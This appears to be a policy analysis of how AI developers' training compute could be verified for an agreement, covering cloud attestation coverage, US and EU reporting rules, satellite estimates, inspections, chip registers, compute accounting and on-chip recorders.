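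The count leaves out most of the world's AI computing. The five developers used about 6.1 million of those 16 million H100e. Epoch AI estimated the 16 million by assuming that chips start work three months after delivery. With a six-month delay, the total would be about 12 million, and the five developers would have used half of it. Either way, other companies owned or used several million H100e. A frontier developer that wanted to hide a run could ask one of these companies to do it. A cloud provider might correctly record that company as the customer and still have no reason to connect the run with the developer.

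The user of a known site can also be unknown. Epoch AI lists no user for a data center at Nusajaya, Malaysia, which had about 280,000 H100e in April 2026 and was due to reach 490,000 by October. That would be enough for a frontier training run.

The estimates also differ in how they count computing that cloud providers use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. When Amazon or Google runs Claude for its own cloud customers, Anthropic pays for the computing and Epoch AI counts it as Anthropic's. This computing was roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models, OpenAI does not pay, and Epoch AI leaves the computing out. If Microsoft's computing for this was a quarter the size of OpenAI's fleet, including it would add about 436,000 H100e to the total. Coverage would then be 51% if Microsoft's reports on it counted as independent and 45% if they did not.

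All these figures describe chips that were available to a developer. Epoch AI does not model how busy they were. If rented chips sit idle more or less often than owned ones, the scheme would cover a different share of the computation performed than of the chips.

A more practical problem is that one developer's computing is spread across several operators. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to different chips at different cloud companies, which its stock market filing calls a "proprietary orchestration layer" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Such software helps keep costs down, but it also makes it easier to divide one project among clouds so that none of them sees a run above the limit.

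The 48% therefore assumes that all the operators take part and combine their records. If Amazon refused, and Canton was wholly Anthropic's, outside operators could no longer attest to at least 685,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e, and overall coverage would fall from 48% to 37%. More importantly, Anthropic would have a place to train where nobody could attest to its work, so losing one operator can undo the assurance that the others provide about the same developer.

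### Which way 2026 is pushing

Developers that rent their compute are growing faster than the rest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing capacity of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. SpaceX has also rented much of its fleet to outsiders, so machines that no independent party could attest to in December 2025 now have an outside tenant.

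Nobody has published estimates for all five developers at the end of 2026, but these trends allow a rough projection, in thousands of H100e:

| Developer | End of 2025 | Assumed change | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 3 times | 5,229 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 4 times | 4,760 |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 2,579 | 2.5 to 3 times | 6,448–7,737 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | What its tenants leave at Colossus 2 | 375–931 |

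OpenAI and Anthropic would then use 9,989 out of a total of 16,812 to 18,657, so coverage would rise to between 54% and 59%. The projection assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of computing every year. Newer chips provide more computing per dollar, which would make the rented part larger, but Anthropic may be paying SpaceX unusually high prices, which would make it smaller. Forecasters whom Epoch AI cited in May expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026, which fits these figures reasonably well.

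If SpaceX and Anthropic ended their agreements in spring 2027 and SpaceX used the machines itself, about 1.1 million H100e would again have no independent operator. On these figures, that would reverse some of the gain, lowering coverage by about six percentage points.

Anthropic's other new capacity comes from more kinds of supplier than before. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company must pay minimums of about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves the capacity unused. In April, Anthropic (2026) also announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, for several gigawatts of TPU capacity that should start to arrive in 2027. Much of Anthropic's growth will therefore stay with large cloud companies.

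But Anthropic has also started Anthropic Direct, a program to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. It leases chips itself and places them in dedicated buildings that other companies run for it. Forlini reports that the lease payments total $125.2 billion over five years, equal to about 45% of the commitments to the three clouds. Anthropic expects the program to make up a growing share of its computing investment. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the first such data center opened in 2026 and that the filing names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services.

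This computing counts toward coverage only if Fluidstack or another partner runs the machines. If the partner handles only the power, cooling and repairs, Anthropic is in effect its own operator. If that were true of a third of Anthropic's computing in the projection, coverage would fall to between 45% and 50%, about where it was at the end of 2025.

OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio, due to open in 2028, raises the same question. Coverage is more likely to rise than fall through 2026 and probably 2027. After that, it will depend on whether the companies that rent buildings to OpenAI and Anthropic also run the computers inside them.

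## Ways to cover clusters that have no independent operator

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train on clusters they run themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic may soon do the same in leased buildings. Governments could require the owners of such clusters to report what hardware they have, and outsiders can already estimate this from photographs. Finding out what the machines were doing would require on-site inspectors or records that the equipment produces itself.

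### A duty to report a large cluster

The US government came close to a reporting rule for owned clusters in 2023. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to impose separate duties on developers, cluster owners and cloud providers.

| Who would report | What triggered the duty | What the report would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological | Training activities and plans, protection of the model weights, results of safety tests |
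| Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster | A peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | The cluster's existence, location and total computing power |
| Cloud provider | A foreign customer's training run above 10²⁶ operations on such a cluster | The customer's identity and the existence of the run |

The duty on owners applied whether or not they rented out their machines, so it would have covered Colossus and Meta's data centers as well as Abilene. The order did not specify a number format for the speed threshold, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*. The threshold is about 50,000 H100e in 8-bit operations and about 100,000 in 16-bit operations. Each building at Abilene exceeds both figures, while CoreWeave's average data center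 is below both, at roughly 25,000 H100e.

An owner would have reported the size of its cluster but not how it used the chips. The cloud provision would not have covered the five frontier developers, because it applied only to foreign customers and all five are American. Oracle, for example, would not have had to report OpenAI's training at Abilene.

The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would notify the department every quarter of large training runs and clusters, including any planned for the next six months, and answer its questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, so the time required was a weak objection to the rule.

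The proposal also fixed two problems in the order. It dropped the requirement that a cluster's machines be in a single data center, so linked sites such as Microsoft's two Fairwater campuses might have counted as one cluster. It also defined training to include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which a narrower definition might have missed.

The Defense Production Act, the law behind the proposed rule, would have required Commerce to keep the reports confidential. That answers the objection about trade secrets, but it would also have prevented Anthropic from using the reports to check on Google. The government would have had to vouch for what it received. The act authorized it to inspect premises and take sworn testimony, but the proposed rule did not provide for inspections.

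A separate proposal from January 2024 would have required cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). Neither rule appears to have taken effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the cluster rule as unfinished in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

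### Whom the present laws bind

Nearly all the AI laws now in force put their duties on the developer.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who must report | What about |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025 | Developer | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, with records of the computation and energy used |
| EU energy reporting rules | In force since 2024 | Owner or operator of a data center with at least 500 kW of IT power | Yearly energy use and efficiency |
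| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Safety policies and serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Developer | Safety policies and serious incidents |

No US federal law appears to require a cluster's owner or a cloud provider to report training runs. The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the information a pact would need, because it makes developers record how much computation they used. But the developer supplies the figure, and a developer hiding a run would leave it out. The EU's energy rules apply to data centers, including the one at Sines in Portugal where Microsoft uses Nscale's machines. But a yearly energy total doesn't separate training from inference, and the largest clusters are in the United States.

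Congress has considered several bills, but none would fill the gap. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed by early January, when this Congress ends, will have to be reintroduced.

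The Remote Access Security Act has gone further. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and it was waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). It would close the gap in export controls on rented chips by letting the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' remote access to them and require licenses for it. The bill doesn't itself require customer checks, but a cloud company would almost certainly need to know who its customer was to apply for a license. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

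Such a law could help at a site such as Nusajaya in Malaysia, whose user is unknown, but it would not help at Prometheus, where an American company uses its own chips in the United States.

### What photographs can measure

Satellite images can be used without a new law or the owner's cooperation. Epoch AI measures a site's cooling equipment to estimate its power capacity, then divides that by the power each chip of the likely type needs. From this it estimates the number of chips and their combined speed. It checks its estimates against permits and company statements, which sometimes also identify the type of chip.

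Each step adds some error. Prometheus is estimated at 770,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's margin of a factor of 1.3 for record-size sites puts the likely range at about 590,000 to 1 million. The 230,000 H100e between the estimate and the top of the range could carry out a run of 10²⁷ operations in about two months at 40% utilization.

Forecasts are less reliable than estimates of what already exists. In November 2025 Epoch AI predicted when five sites would pass 1 GW of total power. Its later estimates allow a comparison, if total power is about 1.3 times IT power:

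| Site | Predicted date for 1 GW | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Passed between December 2025 and March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Passed after April |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | About 0.8 GW in late November |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | About 0.9 GW in late November |
| Abilene | July 2026 | Passed between September and November |

Four of the five were late, some by half a year or more. The companies probably built more slowly than they had planned, which no one can predict from a photograph. Still, Epoch AI also forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and it now puts the site at just under 1.5 million. A developer that used such forecasts to judge when a rival could start a very large run would usually get some warning, but it would also often get a false alarm.

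A rival that relies on satellite images has to trust only whoever interprets them, and it can buy its own images and repeat the analysis. But no image shows what the chips are computing. Satellites pass overhead a few times a day at most, far too rarely to capture the rhythm of a training run. Chillers can't be used to tell training from serving users, because chips need the same ones for both.

Photographs also work best on companies that aren't hiding their data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers. They expect that a company or country breaking an agreement would spread its training run over many smaller sites, and finding all of them could be hard. Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so it is easier to track the chips from the factory.

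### Inspectors and a register of chips

Scher and Thiergart wrote mainly about agreements between governments, such as the United States and China, but they note that many of the same methods would work on companies. In the simplest method, inspectors would visit a data center, count the chips, compare the count with the owner's declaration, and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. This needs no new technology, so governments could start at once if the owner lets the inspectors in.

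A register that listed every chip from the factory onward would make the count more useful. Nvidia and AMD could report the serial numbers of the chips they sold to Meta, and inspectors could look for those chips in Meta's buildings. Missing chips would be a warning sign, because they might be running somewhere else. For Google's TPUs, the register would need figures from Broadcom and from the factories that make the chips.

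Inspectors could check a random sample of racks rather than every chip. If the roughly 440,000 chips that Epoch AI counted at Colossus 2 by June sit in standard racks of 72, they fill about 6,100 racks. If 1% of those racks did not match the register, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch.

Auditors would need to arrive without much warning. The Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, allows "periodic" audits as one of its mechanisms. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that this term doesn't ensure random or short-notice visits, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is standard in arms control. Short notice matters less for a frontier cluster than for a small one, because a few thousand racks are much harder to move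 than a few boxes.

Inspectors could also install electricity meters, which in simulations have detected the rhythm of large training runs. Each building's supply has to be metered, since a meter on the grid connection would miss the power that SpaceX generates on its own for Colossus 2. The inspectors would also need to seal the meters and receive the readings directly, or they would again be relying on the developer's own reports.

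Developers will object that letting outside inspectors into the building is a security risk, and that rivals could learn from the meter readings when a new model is in training. Inspectors can count racks and read meters without logging in to any machine, which removes most of the risk of model theft. The timing of a training run is harder to hide. Inspectors could keep the readings to themselves and tell other developers only whether they had found a violation, but then every developer would have to trust the inspectors' judgment.

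### Accounting for the chip-hours

Counting a site's chips gives an upper limit on how much training they could do, but for a large site that limit is too high to be of much use. Scher and Thiergart describe fuller compute accounting. The data center logs what its chips did, a verifier confirms as many entries as possible, and the owner shows that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

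How many would be too few depends on the size of the fleet. A run of 10²⁷ 8-bit operations takes about 140 million H100e-hours at peak speed and about 350 million at 40% utilization. The table compares those amounts with the most that Prometheus and Google's whole fleet could supply in 90 days, taking Google's fleet as a quarter of the world's 16 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| | Prometheus | Google's fleet |
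|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 770,000 H100e | About 4 million H100e |
| H100e-hours in 90 days | 1.7 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Share needed for the run at 40% utilization | 21% | 4% |
| Share needed for the run at peak speed | 8% | 1.6% |

A verifier at Prometheus could leave a fifth of the chip-hours unexplained and still rule out a training run of ordinary efficiency. At Google, the verifier would have to confirm how 96% of the chip-hours were used, and more than 98% to rule out a very efficient run. Those chip-hours include advertising, maps and the work of Google's cloud customers. The accounting must cover all of a company's sites together.

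The verifier also has to check that the entries are true, and one way is to rerun part of the declared work. The developer hands over the code, the data and copies of the model saved at the start and end of a short stretch of work. The verifier repeats that stretch and checks that it produces the same final model, allowing for small rounding differences. The rerun also shows how long the work should take, so a developer couldn't easily hide a secret run by overstating the hours a permitted one needed.

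Here too, a small sample can be enough to catch false entries. If 4% of the chip-hours in Google's log were false and the verifier repeated 100 stretches of equal size chosen at random, it would have about a 98% chance of picking at least one false entry. The difficulty is secrecy, because the verifier would handle some of the most valuable code and data in the world. Scher and Thiergart say the work would have to be done in a data center that every party trusted not to leak. They call this "a tall order", and no such data center appears to exist.

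Some other proposed methods need no access to code. For example, engineers could divide a cluster into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Text can pass through a slow link, so each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not exchange the much larger updates that training requires.

Suppose each group's outside link carried 10 million bytes per second. That could carry more than a million words a second, but one full exchange of the 2 trillion bytes in a trillion-parameter model would take more than two days, making ordinary large-scale training impractical.

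Reinforcement learning might still be possible over the slow links, because most of its machines only generate practice answers. If only 2% of the model changed in a round, the update would take a little over an hour to send. The slow links would also prevent a developer from switching chips between inference and training, which Anthropic has done at New Carlisle. Developers might accept that restriction on machines they had set aside for inference, which would leave the verifier with fewer chips to examine.

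The people who work on a training run can also provide evidence. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective, and both have long been used to verify other agreements. A large run involves many engineers, and an engineer can explain what the run was for, which metering can't show.

### Records from the chips themselves

A chip that produced its own trustworthy record would make much of this work unnecessary. Nvidia's chips already provide part of this through activity counters and cryptographic checks of software. Nvidia also offers monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, which a data center's owner can choose to install. But in an owned cluster, the developer could alter the readings or switch the software off.

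The proposal with the most political support is for chips to report their location. A server sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Light in a fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is within about 200 km of the server. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

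The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. The Commerce Department could choose timed signals, inspections or statements by companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Congress is considering including the bill in its annual defense act, whose final text is due in December 2026.

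Even if it passes, it will not apply to the five largest clusters, because they are all in the United States. Their locations are already known. Location reports would mainly help show that a developer had no undeclared cluster, and only if the rule also covered chips in the United States.

To record use as well, researchers have proposed putting a secure processor next to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for a verifier to compare with the declared work, or it could control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Those two years have passed, and nobody appears to have announced such a device for a frontier cluster.

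The recorder could also be placed in the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes fingerprinting all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This would avoid altering every chip, but it too is only a proposal.

Different clusters would need different installers. Nvidia could build a recorder into the chips it sells to Meta and SpaceX, and both companies would have reason to trust it more than they trust each other. Google designs its own TPUs, so it would be designing the recorder meant to check its own work. Outside experts would have to examine the design and then confirm that the factory had followed it. Adding devices to chips already in use would be slower still, because someone would have to open every server and the owner would lose computing time during the work.

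If every new chip carried a recorder from a certain date, and the capacity sold each quarter kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, chips with recorders would make up 60% of all the capacity ever sold after one year and 84% after two. But the older chips would still amount to millions of H100 equivalents, and a developer could save them for work it wanted to hide, so inspectors would have to watch them in person.

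Security is the most serious objection to all such devices. A recorder that can read a chip's memory would attract spies, and one that can cut a chip off from its neighbors could let an attacker shut down a data center. The designers respond by limiting what leaves the device, so the verifier receives only a yes or no, or an encrypted record that the developer has to open when challenged. Developers may eventually accept this, but they would want years of hostile testing first.

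No developer gains much by going first. If only Google opened its data centers to inspectors, it would bear the cost and the risk and learn nothing about Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic could change that by refusing cloud attestation until Google, Meta and SpaceXAI admitted inspectors. A government could also require every developer to admit inspectors at the same time, as the Commerce Department nearly did with quarterly reporting.
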